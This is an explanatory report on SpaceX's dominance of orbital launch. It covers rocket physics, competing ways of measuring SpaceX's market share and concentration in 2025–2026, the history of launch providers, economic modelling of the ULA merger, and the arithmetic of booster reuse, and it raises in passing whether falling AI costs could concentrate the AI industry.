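# How space launch came to be dominated by SpaceX, and whether falling costs could do the same in AI

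## How orbital launch works and how its market is measured

Orbital launch puts satellites, cargo and people into orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union did it first, in 1957, the United States followed within months, and about a dozen countries have since built rockets that can do it. For most of that history, each rocket flew once and fell into the sea. SpaceX, a private American firm that Elon Musk founded in 2002, learned to land the largest part of its Falcon 9 rocket and fly it again. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) estimates that the average cost of lifting a kilogram to low orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to under $4,000 by 2025. SpaceX carried about four-fifths of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, even though cheaper access might have been expected to attract many competitors.

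Some of the costs of artificial intelligence are also falling fast, which raises the question of whether cheaper AI could leave one firm dominant, as cheaper launch left one firm with most of the traffic to orbit. Marcuzzi and Terzi, a historian and an economist who compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, think the same dynamics could apply to AI, though they mention it only in passing. The candidates are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. SpaceX has joined them by merging with Musk's AI company, xAI. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026), AI accounted for $7.72 billion of the firm's $10.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026.

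SpaceX's share of orbital launch in 2025 ranges from 21% to 85%, depending on what is counted.

### Getting to orbit

An object stays in orbit because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. In low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km in altitude, that takes 7 to 8 km per second. Much of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband network, orbits at roughly 450 to 560 km.

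Reaching such a speed is hard because a rocket must carry all its propellant with it. The rocket equation gives the change in speed, Δv, that a rocket gets from burning its propellant:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. Gravity and air resistance raise the Δv needed to reach low orbit to about 9.4 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, typical of kerosene engines, m₀ has to be about 23 times m₁. Propellant then makes up about 96% of the rocket's mass at lift-off, and the remaining 4% has to include the tanks, engines, structure and payload.

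Engineers get around this by building rockets in stages. Each stage has its own engines and tanks, and drops away once it is empty so the rest of the rocket doesn't have to carry it. The first and largest stage, the booster, burns for the first few minutes and then separates. A smaller upper stage carries the payload (the satellite, capsule or cargo being launched) the rest of the way. Falcon 9 has two stages, and SpaceX recovers the booster but discards the upper stage.

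### Cost, price and natural monopoly

Launch cost is what the provider spends on a flight, and launch price is what an outside customer pays for it. The difference is the provider's margin. Cost and price don't necessarily fall together.

Most SpaceX flights have a cost but no price, because they carry the company's own Starlink satellites. SpaceX filed an S-1, the disclosure document required by American law, as it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. Live in the Future quotes the filing as saying that SpaceX books no internal revenue for launching its own satellites and instead adds the launch costs to the value of the satellites. New Space Economy points out that the S-1 also doesn't give a simple internal cost for a Falcon 9 flight. For years the public debate relied on price lists, speeches and analysts' estimates, so a chart labelled "launch cost" may well show prices.

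The other term that matters here is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. For two firms that would produce Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

It usually holds because of a large fixed cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a reusable rocket and its launch sites costs $1 billion, and each flight then costs $20 million. One firm flying 100 times spends $3 billion. Two firms flying 50 times each spend $4 billion in total, because each has to pay for its own rocket and launch sites. The advantage of having one firm shrinks as the number of flights grows, and it can vanish if flights become more expensive once the firm's pads, crews and airspace reach capacity.

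The inequality is about costs, not market shares. A firm can hold 80% of a market because it is better run or entered first, even if two firms could serve that market at no greater total cost. A market can also satisfy the inequality and still have several firms because a government pays to keep them in it. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that some economists have suggested space transport could be a natural monopoly, and they list reuse, learning through repetition, and SpaceX's ownership of both rockets and satellites as forces that push that way. Their figures for SpaceX's market share are consistent with a natural monopoly but cannot establish one, because a test would need cost data that SpaceX does not publish.

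### What SpaceX's share is a share of

BryceTech, an American consultancy that tracks the industry, published the fullest breakdown of 2025 launches in its *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. It counted 325 orbital launches, 165 of them (51%) by SpaceX. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), China's main state-owned space company, flew 68. Rocket Lab, an American firm that launches small rockets mostly from New Zealand, flew 18, and Roscosmos, the Russian state corporation, flew 17.

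Other counts differ slightly. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites the trade publication SpaceNews for a total of 324, excluding test flights of Starship, SpaceX's much larger new rocket. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell counts 329. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) attributes most of the difference to his inclusion of three Starship tests that reached near-orbital altitudes. SpaceX made about half of the launches by any of these counts.

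The choice of unit matters far more. SpaceX launched 3,854 of the year's 4,544 spacecraft, or 85%, and 2,225 of 2,712 tonnes, or 82%. Counting spacecraft gives a one-kilogram student satellite the same weight as a six-tonne telecommunications satellite. Measuring mass corrects for that but ignores destination, and delivering a tonne to geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, takes much more launch capacity than delivering it to a Starlink altitude. Launches are the natural unit for measuring practice and reliability, but a small Rocket Lab vehicle counts for as much as a Falcon 9.

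Most of SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* gives 122 Starlink flights for the year, while Wall (2026), in *A vision of the future*, gives 123. These flights are captive demand, meaning that SpaceX flew them for itself and no rival could bid for them. Excluding them, SpaceX made 42 or 43 of some 200 launches, about 21%, while CASC made 68, about a third.

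The same subtraction works for the other two units. Forrester (2026), in *SpaceX*, counts 3,180 Starlink satellites launched in 2025. The newsletter Charting the Rubicon, citing the S-1, reports that 312 of the 2,213 tonnes SpaceX put into orbit that year belonged to customers. Because these figures come from different counts, the right-hand column below is approximate.

| Unit, 2025 | SpaceX, all flights | SpaceX, without its own satellites |
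|---|---|---|
| Launches | 165 of 325 (51%) | 43 of 203 (21%) |
| Spacecraft | 3,854 of 4,544 (85%) | about 670 of 1,360 (49%) |
| Mass | 2,225 of 2,712 tonnes (82%) | about 310 of 800 tonnes (39%) |

Excluding Starlink, SpaceX trails CASC only in number of launches. It still leads in mass, with roughly 310 tonnes launched for customers against CASC's 260, and in number of spacecraft, carrying about half of all other operators' spacecraft.

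The right-hand column comes closer to showing how much choice customers have, since market share ordinarily means a share of business that several sellers could have won. The left-hand column is better for judging whether launch is a natural monopoly. The cost of a flight depends on how often the booster, pad and crew are used, and a Starlink flight spreads the fixed costs just as well as a paying one does. Excluding Starlink would hide most of the output over which SpaceX spreads those costs.

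### How concentrated the market is

Economists often compress a set of shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), here called the concentration index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Market shares are squared so that large firms count for most of the total. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800.

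By BryceTech's launch counts, SpaceX's 50.8% share of launches adds 50.8², or about 2,580, to the index, and CASC's 20.9% share adds 20.9², or about 440. Rocket Lab and Roscosmos add about 30 each, and the other providers, with 57 launches in total, add about 25 combined. The index is therefore about 3,100.

Grouping launches by country raises the index. American providers flew 193 times in 2025 and Chinese providers 93, together 88% of the world's launches. Their squared percentage shares are about 3,530 and 820, and Russia and the rest add a little under 40, so the index is about 4,400. This treats all Chinese providers as one supplier, although Aviation Week counts ten Chinese organisations that flew 25 types of rocket between them. The national grouping makes sense for a government worried about access to orbit in a crisis, but grouping by provider is more useful to a satellite company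 looking for a launch.

Measured by mass launched, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is about 6,800. Nearly all of that comes from SpaceX's 82% share, which contributes 82², or about 6,700. Measured by number of launches, excluding Starlink, the index is about 1,800, right at the threshold above which US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated. Depending on the measure, the same industry in the same year can look like anything from a borderline case to something close to a monopoly.

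### The 94% figure

One figure from Marcuzzi and Terzi has been widely misreported. They give SpaceX 94% of the American market in 2025, based on the share of US mass to orbit carried by each manufacturer's rockets. *SpaceX's hold over orbit matches East India Company's grip on maritime trade* (2026), a Bennett School of Public Policy news item from Terzi's own university, describes the 94% as a share of all US launches.

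The 94% figure is correct for SpaceX's share of mass, but not for its share of launches. On BryceTech's count, SpaceX flew 165 of 193 American launches, or 85%. The two shares are easy to confuse because excluding Rocket Lab's 18 flights lowers the American total to 175 and raises SpaceX's share of launches to 94%. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which uses McDowell's data and lists Rocket Lab separately from the United States, also gives SpaceX 94%, with 170 of 181 attempts.

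Marcuzzi and Terzi give CASC 93% of its domestic market, and it is similarly unclear what that share measures. It cannot be a share of launches, since CASC flew 68 of China's 93 launches, or 73%. It is presumably a share of mass too.

SpaceX's worldwide share is roughly 80%, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. The same news item gives "around 75%" in one paragraph and "approaching 80%" in another. The working paper gives close to 80%, BryceTech's tonnages work out at 82%, and the S-1, as Charting the Rubicon reports it, claims more than 80%. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because owners do not always disclose what a satellite weighs and BryceTech fills the gaps with estimates. McDowell's world total for 2025, in Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, is 3,194 tonnes, almost a fifth above BryceTech's 2,712 tonnes. (His figure for the United States alone is coincidentally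 also 2,712 tonnes.)

### The count for 2026

By 26 November, there had been 276 orbital launches in 2026, 158 with American rockets and 85 with Chinese ones. The two countries' rockets accounted for 88% of launches, the same share as in 2025, and the concentration index by country was about 4,300. Each country's share of the mass launched has also barely changed. By late September, according to McDowell's figures, the United States had launched 1,811 of 2,121 tonnes (85%) and China 215 tonnes (10%).

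SpaceX's share of launches has slipped. Wall, writing in early December, counts 125 Falcon 9 flights for the year so far, 85 of them for Starlink. Together with Starship's two orbital flights, that is about 46% of the world's launches, down from 51%. SpaceX's share of spacecraft has also fallen, at least temporarily. BryceTech reports in *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026) that other companies launched 31% of the second quarter's 1,150 spacecraft, compared with 15% over the whole of 2025. One quarter may not indicate a trend, because a few satellite networks now account for so much of the traffic that quarterly totals mostly follow their deployment schedules, as BryceTech cautions in *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026).

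Launches have also slipped for a more specific reason, which is that SpaceX is moving Starlink from Falcon 9 to Starship. November 2026 was the first month in four years in which it flew no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9. Starship's flight that month carried 26 of the new, larger V3 satellites, according to Xataka's *SpaceX pasó todo el mes de noviembre sin lanzar ni un solo* (2026), and Wall puts the current version's capacity at about 60. A Falcon 9 flight in December 2025 carried 29 of the smaller satellites. If the move goes to plan, SpaceX will need fewer launches to put up the same mass, and its share of launches could keep falling while its share of mass rises.

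## How launch spread from two states to many, 1957–2010

SpaceX carried out half of the world's launches in 2025, but the Soviet Union once held a larger share. In 1982 it attempted 108 orbital launches and the United States 18, according to Voronoiapp (2026), a data-visualisation site, and almost no one else launched that year. By 2010 about ten states or groups of states could reach orbit, and several of them sold launches to private customers. Launches were still expensive, however, and the American military had gone from two suppliers of large rockets to one.

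### Missiles that could reach orbit

The first launchers were ballistic missiles carrying a satellite in place of a warhead. An intercontinental missile has to reach about 7 km/s, most of the way to orbital speed, so a lighter payload or a small extra stage is enough for it to reach orbit. The Soviet R-7 first flew an intercontinental distance on 21 August 1957. Six weeks later a modified R-7 launched Sputnik 1, the first satellite.

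The United States first tried Vanguard, a rocket the Navy had developed mainly from research rockets, but it exploded on the pad in December 1957. Eight weeks later the Army launched the satellite Explorer 1 on a Juno I, a descendant of its Redstone missile. The Thor, Atlas and Titan missiles then became launchers too.

Defence budgets had therefore already paid for the engines, factories, test ranges and trained crews. A state without a large missile programme would have had to pay for all of these just to launch a few satellites. The two superpowers also had enough money to keep trying after failures. American rockets failed to reach orbit 15 times in 1958, which Jonathan's Space Pages lists as the most failures by any country in a year. Civil spending added to the military funding, and by 1966 NASA alone received more than 4% of the American federal budget. With that much public money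 available, more than half a dozen American companies attempted orbit in the decade after Sputnik, according to O'Connor and Curlee's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*.

| Launch attempts | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 9 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966 | 51 | 77 | 0 |
| 1975 | 93 | 30 | 3 |
| 1982 | 108 | 18 | 1 |
| 1990 | 79 | 27 | 5 |
| 2000 | 36 | 28 | 5 |
| 2005 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
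| 2010 | 31 | 15 | 15 |

The Soviet Union passed the United States in number of launches in 1967 and stayed ahead for almost three decades. These counts overstate its lead in capability, because many of its satellites did not last long. Kosmos 1149, a photographic spy satellite, went up on 9 January 1980 and came down two weeks later. American spy satellites of the time worked for months or years, so the United States needed fewer rockets.

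The missile designs stayed in use for decades. The Space Review counts 1,698 launches of the R-7 family in the 52 years after Sputnik, a third of the world's 5,038. Russia still depends on the Soyuz, a member of that family. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Reigniting Rocket Competition* (2025), the American military used rockets that dated from the 1950s until a programme of the 1990s replaced them.

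### Who entered, and why

| First orbit | Entrant | Rocket | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | France | Diamant A | Independence from the United States, alongside a nuclear missile force |
| February 1970 | Japan | Lambda-4S | Scientific research and prestige |
| April 1970 | China | Long March 1 | Missile capability and prestige |
| October 1971 | Britain | Black Arrow | Testing satellite technology |
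| December 1979 | European Space Agency | Ariane 1 | Independent access, then revenue |
| July 1980 | India | SLV | Technological self-reliance |
| September 1988 | Israel | Shavit | Its own reconnaissance satellites |
| 1991–1992 | Ukraine and Russia | Tsyklon, Soyuz | Inheritance from the Soviet Union |
| February 2009 | Iran | Safir | Missile capability and prestige |

North Korea followed in 2012 and South Korea in 2013, and the list has continued to grow.

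Few of these entrants expected to make money. Israel, for example, launches westward over the Mediterranean, against the Earth's rotation, so that its rockets don't cross its neighbours' territory. The rockets can carry much less this way, but a government that wants its own spy satellites can accept this.

Britain gave up its launch programme because of cost. Ministers cancelled the Black Arrow rocket in July 1971 because American launches would be cheaper, though the one already at the launch site flew successfully three months later. Britain remains the only state to have developed the ability to reach orbit and then given it up. Most of the others kept flying their own rockets for decades when they could have bought launches abroad for less.

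Europe's motive for building rockets changed over time. France and West Germany had built a communications satellite, Symphonie, but their joint European rocket, Europa, never reached orbit. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie on condition that it did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite operator in which American interests were strongest. European governments concluded that they could not build a satellite industry while depending on other countries' rockets, so they funded the Ariane rocket.

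Even with these new entrants, the two superpowers accounted for over 90% of launches in those 52 years. By The Space Review's count, Soviet and Russian rockets accounted for 60.5% and American rockets for 30%.

### How a commercial market formed

In 1980 the European partners set up Arianespace, the first company founded to sell launches. Its main rival was NASA, a government agency that planned to fly nearly all American payloads, including commercial satellites, on the Space Shuttle and charged customers far less than a flight cost. American manufacturers were winding down their older expendable rockets, which fly only once.

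The Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. That August President Reagan took commercial satellites off the Shuttle. The United States made only nine launch attempts in both 1986 and 1987, its lowest annual totals since 1957, and its manufacturers had to restart rocket production. Arianespace also had a failure in 1986 and stopped launching for more than a year, but it returned with a full order book and held about half of the commercial market for much of the following decade.

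A February 1988 directive then instructed American agencies to encourage private launch services "without direct Federal subsidy" (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026, *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*).

After the Soviet collapse, Russia entered the commercial launch market with large factories and an urgent need for foreign currency. Lockheed formed a joint venture to market the Russian Proton rocket, which first carried a Western commercial satellite in 1996. The venture became part of International Launch Services, which sold launches on both Proton and the American Atlas. Boeing joined Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian firms in Sea Launch, which began flying a Ukrainian rocket from a converted drilling platform in the Pacific in 1999.

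The United States restricted competition from these newcomers. Its agreements with Russia, in force until the end of 2000, limited how many large commercial satellites Russia could launch and how far it could undercut Western prices. A similar agreement covered China, which had begun launching American-built satellites in 1990. American satellite makers helped investigate Chinese launch failures in 1995 and 1996, and Congress worried that their advice had improved Chinese missiles. From 1999, American export law treated commercial satellites as munitions. Nearly every commercial satellite contained American parts, so China lost most of its foreign launch customers. China's launches still rose, from five in 2000 to fifteen in 2010, because its own government kept ordering them.

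By the middle of the decade three companies sold most launches of large commercial satellites. In 2005 Arianespace flew five Ariane 5s, International Launch Services flew four Protons and an Atlas V for commercial customers, and Sea Launch flew four times. That gives the first two about 36% each and Sea Launch 29%. The concentration index for those 14 flights is about 3,400, slightly above the 3,100 for all launches by provider in 2025. (Ariane 5 usually carried two satellites, so Arianespace's share by satellite was larger.)

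### Why many suppliers did not bring low prices

SpaceX's S-1 puts NASA's historical average launch cost at about $18,500 per kilogram, according to Zou and Burch's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*. SpaceX has an interest in a high benchmark, but nobody disputes that launch stayed expensive.

One reason was that each provider flew so little. The world averaged fewer than a hundred launches a year between 1957 and 2009, divided among several countries and many types of rocket. A provider flying five or ten times a year has few flights over which to spread its fixed costs, and it learns slowly. Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern known as the learning curve or Wright's law. NASA's figure for aerospace is about 15% per doubling. If ten equal providers shared all the world's launches, each would have a tenth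 of the experience of a single provider that flew them all, and by that rule its unit cost would be about 70% higher. The rockets were also expendable, so each flight required a new one.

Guaranteed government customers removed much of the pressure on launch providers to improve. Su and colleagues examined 1,934 government launches on medium and heavy rockets between 1985 and 2024 and found that only 7.5% used a foreign rocket. Two-fifths of those were Russian missions on Ukrainian rockets left over from the Soviet Union. The Chinese government never bought a foreign launch. Governments were also the largest customers for most of the period, apart from a few years in the late 1990s when the telecommunications boom produced a surge of commercial satellites.

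Subsidies then covered the cost of launching so rarely. European governments paid to develop Ariane 5 and from 2005 also paid part of the fixed costs of keeping it in service. Such support lets a provider survive on a handful of launches, and its survival keeps other providers' launch rates low too.

Even customers who were free to choose had reason to be wary of the cheapest rocket. The Space Review gives the American Delta a historical success rate of 96% and Proton 89%. For a $1 billion satellite, that difference adds $70 million in expected losses, which could cancel out most of a discount. Customers had even more reason to be wary of new suppliers, which had no record at all.

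### The merger that created United Launch Alliance

The United States tried competition at home. In 1994 the Pentagon began the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme to replace its missile-derived rockets with cheaper ones. Lockheed Martin developed the Atlas V and Boeing the Delta IV, and both first flew in 2002. The rivalry was fierce enough that prosecutors charged two Boeing employees with industrial espionage.

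Both firms had counted on commercial orders, which collapsed along with the telecommunications boom. Boeing withdrew the Delta IV from the commercial market in 2003. The Pentagon supported both suppliers with additional contracts of $500 million, and by 2006 it was paying their fixed costs outright and buying each launch at its variable cost. It did so because a presidential directive required "assured access to space", which officials took to mean at least two independent suppliers of medium and heavy launches.

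In May 2005 the two firms agreed to combine their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). American law and security policy required the government to buy these launches from American firms, and no others could supply them. MLex's *Lockheed-Boeing joint venture elicits warning from FTC's Moiseyev on monopoly concerns* (2006) quotes a letter to the Pentagon from an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, saying that the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly".

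The Pentagon wanted the two companies to combine their launch businesses anyway, mainly for reliability. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) explains that a single workforce would assemble and launch more rockets a year than either company's could alone, and so would make fewer mistakes. Each rocket would also benefit from improvements to the other. The Pentagon would still have two families of rocket, so a fault in one need not ground every launch, but it would have only one company supplying them.

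The FTC (2006) approved the deal by five votes to none. It set conditions on ULA's dealings with other companies but did not try to restore competition between Atlas and Delta. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, Boeing and Lockheed Martin had to consider rival launch companies fairly when buying launches for government satellites, and all three had to protect outsiders' confidential information.

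One of those potential rivals was SpaceX, which filed an objection in October 2006. It had yet to reach orbit. The FTC thought its prospects uncertain and put the cost of designing and developing a new rocket of this class at over a billion dollars. That proved too high for SpaceX, which spent about $400 million on the first, expendable Falcon 9 and perhaps $100 million on the smaller Falcon 1 before it, according to Payload's *Why Is SpaceX The Master of Launch?*

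It is unclear how much the FTC relied on such an entrant. In its 2006 analysis, the FTC said new entry was unlikely to undo the merger's harm to competition. Yet *Competition Policy Retrospective*, a later law-review article on the merger, describes the prospect of entry as a key consideration. William Kovacic, a commissioner who voted for the merger, later wrote that the FTC had approved it on the assumption that the Pentagon and NASA would do their best to help new firms enter the market.

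### What the merger was worth

Su and colleagues estimate what would have happened if the FTC had blocked the deal, starting with reliability. Across their 1,934 launches, doubling the number of times a rocket family flew in the previous two years raises its chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points. About 4% of launches fail, so this removes roughly a third of failures. For the 122 Atlas V and Delta IV flights in their data, doubling recent experience would have cut expected failures from 3.7 to 2.6.

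They then model the American government as a buyer with 20 opportunities a year to order a launch. Each time, the suppliers bid and the government either picks a rocket or launches nothing. Every rocket family has a stock of know-how, K, which rises with launches and halves in a year without any. Apart from random variation, the cost of a launch is

c = A × K^(−0.234)

where A is a constant for each type of rocket. Doubling K multiplies the cost by 0.85, in line with NASA's figure. Know-how also makes a launch more valuable to the buyer, since it is less likely to fail. The value of ordering a launch, relative to not launching, is

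u = b + 1.55 ln K − 0.63p

where p is the price in thousands of dollars per kilogram and b depends on the rocket and the period. On these estimates a doubling of know-how is worth about $25 million to the government on a typical launch. Both sides look ahead, so a supplier may bid low now to gain experience and the government may buy a launch partly to keep a supplier in practice.

The simulation represents the merger by assuming only that, after 2006, each Atlas V launch also adds to know-how for the Delta IV, and vice versa. The table gives simulated averages for 2002–2016, in 2010 dollars.

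| | Merger in 2006 | Merger blocked | One firm from 2002, no shared learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kg of capacity | $10,470 | $10,050 | $10,130 |
| Government launches per year | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Government's surplus per year | $0.36bn | $0.29bn | $0.29bn |
| Suppliers' variable profit per year | $0.13bn | $0.01bn | $0.01bn |

Blocking the merger would have lowered the price by 4% but nearly halved the number of launches. The government's surplus, the value of its launches minus what it pays, would have fallen by about a fifth. Su and colleagues estimate that, looking forward from 2007, the merger was worth $2.48 billion more to the government than continued competition.

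The merged firm, as a monopolist, charges the government less than two competing firms would while its rockets are new, because it can be sure of keeping the benefit of whatever it learns, but it charges more later. When both rockets are at the lowest level of know-how, a launch costs about $16,600 per kilogram. Two competing firms would bid about $14,700 on average, and the merged firm only $12,800. Once both rockets are at the highest level, the cost falls to $8,800, and the merged firm charges $12,300, compared with $11,200 under competition.

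In the model, the long-run value of the market to the buyer and suppliers together is $13.9 billion with the merger and $6.9 billion without it, and ULA gets about two-thirds of the gain. A government that ran both rockets itself and paid only their costs would do better still, ordering almost 17 launches a year. State control would lose that advantage only if it raised costs by more than about 38%.

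In *In Space No One Can See Your HHI*, the International Center for Law & Economics welcomes the study as a case in which a merger to monopoly was probably a good idea despite looking terrible on the usual measures. But the result depends heavily on shared learning. Without it, a single firm does no better for the government than two, and slightly worse over the long run (last column). Su and colleagues tested weaker sharing and found that with none, simulated launches after the merger fell by about a third, to below the number ULA actually flew. That is evidence that some learning was shared, but only if the rest of the model is right.

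The model also understates how much prices rose after the merger. In the data, the average price rose by a third, from about $8,200 per kilogram before the merger to $11,000 after it. In the fitted model, it rises by only 8%, from $9,700 to $10,500, which probably makes the merger look better for the government than it was. These prices also exclude some of what the Pentagon paid, since separate contracts covered ULA's infrastructure, and the model leaves out the fixed cost of keeping each rocket in service.

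It also seems implausible that blocking the merger would have halved government launches. In the model, the government can go without a launch whenever the bids are unattractive, but a military that relies on satellites for navigation and reconnaissance has to replace them. If it had kept buying launches at close to the actual rate, Boeing and Lockheed Martin would both have gained experience, and the case for merging them would have been weaker.

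In the model, competition benefits the government much more when the rival has a cheaper rocket. From 2017, when Falcon 9 began flying national security missions, having SpaceX compete with ULA is worth $7.8 billion to the government, about three times the estimated gain from the merger. It also raises the chance that ULA will replace its old rockets in a given year from 6% to 14%, because competition from Falcon 9 leaves ULA so little profit on the old ones to protect. Su and colleagues take SpaceX's arrival as given, so their estimates cannot show whether the merger made it easier or harder for SpaceX to enter the market.

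## How reusing a booster lowers the cost of a launch

Before SpaceX began to recover boosters, most of the cost of a launch went into hardware that flew once. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012) put such hardware at about 70% of the recurring cost of expendable rockets, ranging from 55% for the Titan IV to 85% for the Delta II. The industry argued for years about whether recovering the booster, the largest piece of this hardware, would save money, because a rocket that has to land lifts less and the booster needs ships, crews and repairs before it can fly again.

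### From lift-off to the next flight

The nine engines on Falcon 9's booster burn for about two and a half minutes. They shut down about 70 km up, above nearly all of the atmosphere, and the two stages separate. The upper stage then lights its single engine and takes about six more minutes to reach orbit. On the way it drops the fairing, the two-part shell that shields a satellite from the air during ascent. The halves come down under parachutes, and SpaceX's boats collect them.

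The booster is still rising when small gas thrusters turn it round. If the payload was light enough to leave sufficient propellant, three engines relight for a boostback burn, which reverses the booster's sideways motion and sends it back towards the launch site. With a heavier payload, the booster skips that burn and follows its arc to an uncrewed ship several hundred kilometres out at sea. An entry burn then slows it before the thicker air can overheat it, and four lattice-shaped fins steer it down. A final burn, usually on one engine, slows it almost to a stop as it touches down on four legs, eight or nine minutes after lift-off.

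SpaceX then brings the booster back to a hangar, inspects it, replaces worn parts, attaches a new upper stage and flies it again. Forrester reports Musk as saying that cleaning the turbines of all nine engines is difficult.

The upper stage is much harder to bring back. *Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (Ragab, Cheatwood and colleagues, 2015) gives typical speeds of 3 to 6 km/s for lower stages and 7 to 8 km/s for an upper stage in low orbit. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a kilogram moving at 7.5 km/s has to lose more than six times as much energy as one moving at 3 km/s. In April 2017 Musk was "fairly confident" that SpaceX could reuse the upper stage by late 2018 (Fortune, 2017). SpaceX never reused a Falcon 9 upper stage, and left that goal for Starship.

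### What landing takes from the payload

A rocket can lift more if it does not have to land, mainly because a powered landing uses so much propellant (Timm, 2023, *Economics of Rocket Reusability*). The rocket equation shows roughly how much. Suppose a booster weighs about 25 tonnes empty, and its engines have to slow it by about 1.5 km/s while air drag removes the rest of its speed. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the booster has to weigh e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much before these burns as after them, so it has to hold back about 16 tonnes of propellant.

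The landing propellant, legs and fins add weight to the booster without adding to the payload's speed. The upper stage therefore starts its burn at a lower speed and has to carry less payload to reach orbit. A boostback burn reduces the payload further. Because the booster doesn't go to orbit, each kilogram of landing equipment on it reduces the payload by only a fraction of a kilogram, whereas each kilogram on the upper stage would reduce it by a full kilogram.

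Ragab and colleagues put the payload loss at 30% for a landing at sea. SpaceX's published terms are consistent with that. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), SpaceX offers up to 5.5 tonnes to the standard transfer orbit for geostationary satellites, and more only on a fully expendable rocket. SpaceX has long listed 8.3 tonnes for the expendable version, which makes the loss about a third.

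### The cost of a kilogram over several flights

A short formula brings these effects together. Take the cost of an expendable launch as 1, and suppose each booster flies n times. The cost per kilogram, relative to the expendable rocket, is

[B/n + R(1 − 1/n) + E] / (1 − p)

B is the booster's share of the cost, which n flights now split. R is the cost of recovering and refurbishing the booster before each flight after the first. E covers everything SpaceX throws away or spends on each flight, including the upper stage, and p is the fraction of payload lost.

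For example, suppose that B = 0.6, R = 0.06, E = 0.4 and p = 0.3. B and E follow a breakdown that Musk gave in 2018, in which the booster accounted for about 60% of the cost, the upper stage for 20%, the fairing for 10% and the launch itself for 10%. R is a tenth of the booster's cost, and p is the loss that Ragab and colleagues estimate.

| Flights per booster | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
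|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Landing a booster but never flying it again makes each kilogram 43% more expensive to launch than discarding the booster. Reuse becomes cheaper by the third flight, and most of the saving is reached by the tenth. However often the booster flies, reuse alone can cut the cost per kilogram by at most about a third.

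Setting the formula equal to 1 gives the number of flights at which reuse breaks even. When B and E add up to 1, it is

n* = (B − R) / (B − R − p)

which comes to 0.54/0.24, or 2.25 flights, in this example. Reuse can never pay if p is as large as B − R, because the rocket then loses at least as much of its payload as it saves of its cost.

Musk's cost breakdown implies that reuse could cut the cost of a launch at most tenfold, because the 10% that SpaceX spends on the launch itself would remain even if the entire rocket came back, needed no repairs and lost no payload. Elvis (2016), in *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?*, also thought a factor of ten or more conceivable, perhaps by the late 2020s. Any saving beyond tenfold has to come from cheaper operations. Claims for much larger savings usually start from the price of fuel, which Fortune put at only $200,000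 to $300,000 a mission. A presentation in NASA's archive, *Is it Worth It?*, quotes a prediction that aeroplane-like reuse could cut the cost of reaching space "by as much as a factor of a hundred".

### How many flights reuse needs to pay

ULA argued for years that SpaceX's way of reusing boosters would save little money. According to FlightGlobal, Tory Bruno, then ULA's chief executive, told an industry symposium that reusing the booster might cut the price of going to space by 25 to 30% if reuse were free. Because it isn't, he put the break-even point at about ten flights and said a booster would have to fly about 15 times to make reuse worthwhile. Musk replied to the ULA figure in August 2020 that Falcon 9 was "roughly even with 2 flights, definitely ahead with 3".

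| | Musk | ULA |
|---|---|---|
| Payload lost | Under 40%, for booster and fairing recovery | 30% for a landing at sea |
| Cost that reuse could save | Booster 60%, fairing another 10% | 25–30% if reuse were free |
| Recovery and refurbishment | Under 10% | An added cost, along with dearer boosters |
| Break-even | 2 flights | About 10 flights |

Musk's answer roughly follows from his assumptions if the fairing counts as reused hardware. With B = 0.7 and R = 0.07, reuse breaks even at 2.7 flights if the rocket loses the full 40% of its payload, and at 1.9 flights if it loses 30%. If SpaceX recovered only the booster and lost 40% of the payload, it would need almost four flights to break even.

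The two sides disagree most about B, the booster's share of a launch's cost. With R at 0.06 and p at 0.3, lowering B from 60% to 39% and raising E to match moves break-even from 2.25 flights to 11. If B is 36%, reuse never breaks even. Bruno puts the share lower still, at 25 to 30%, so his estimate of ten flights must assume a smaller payload loss, or his percentage must already account for the loss.

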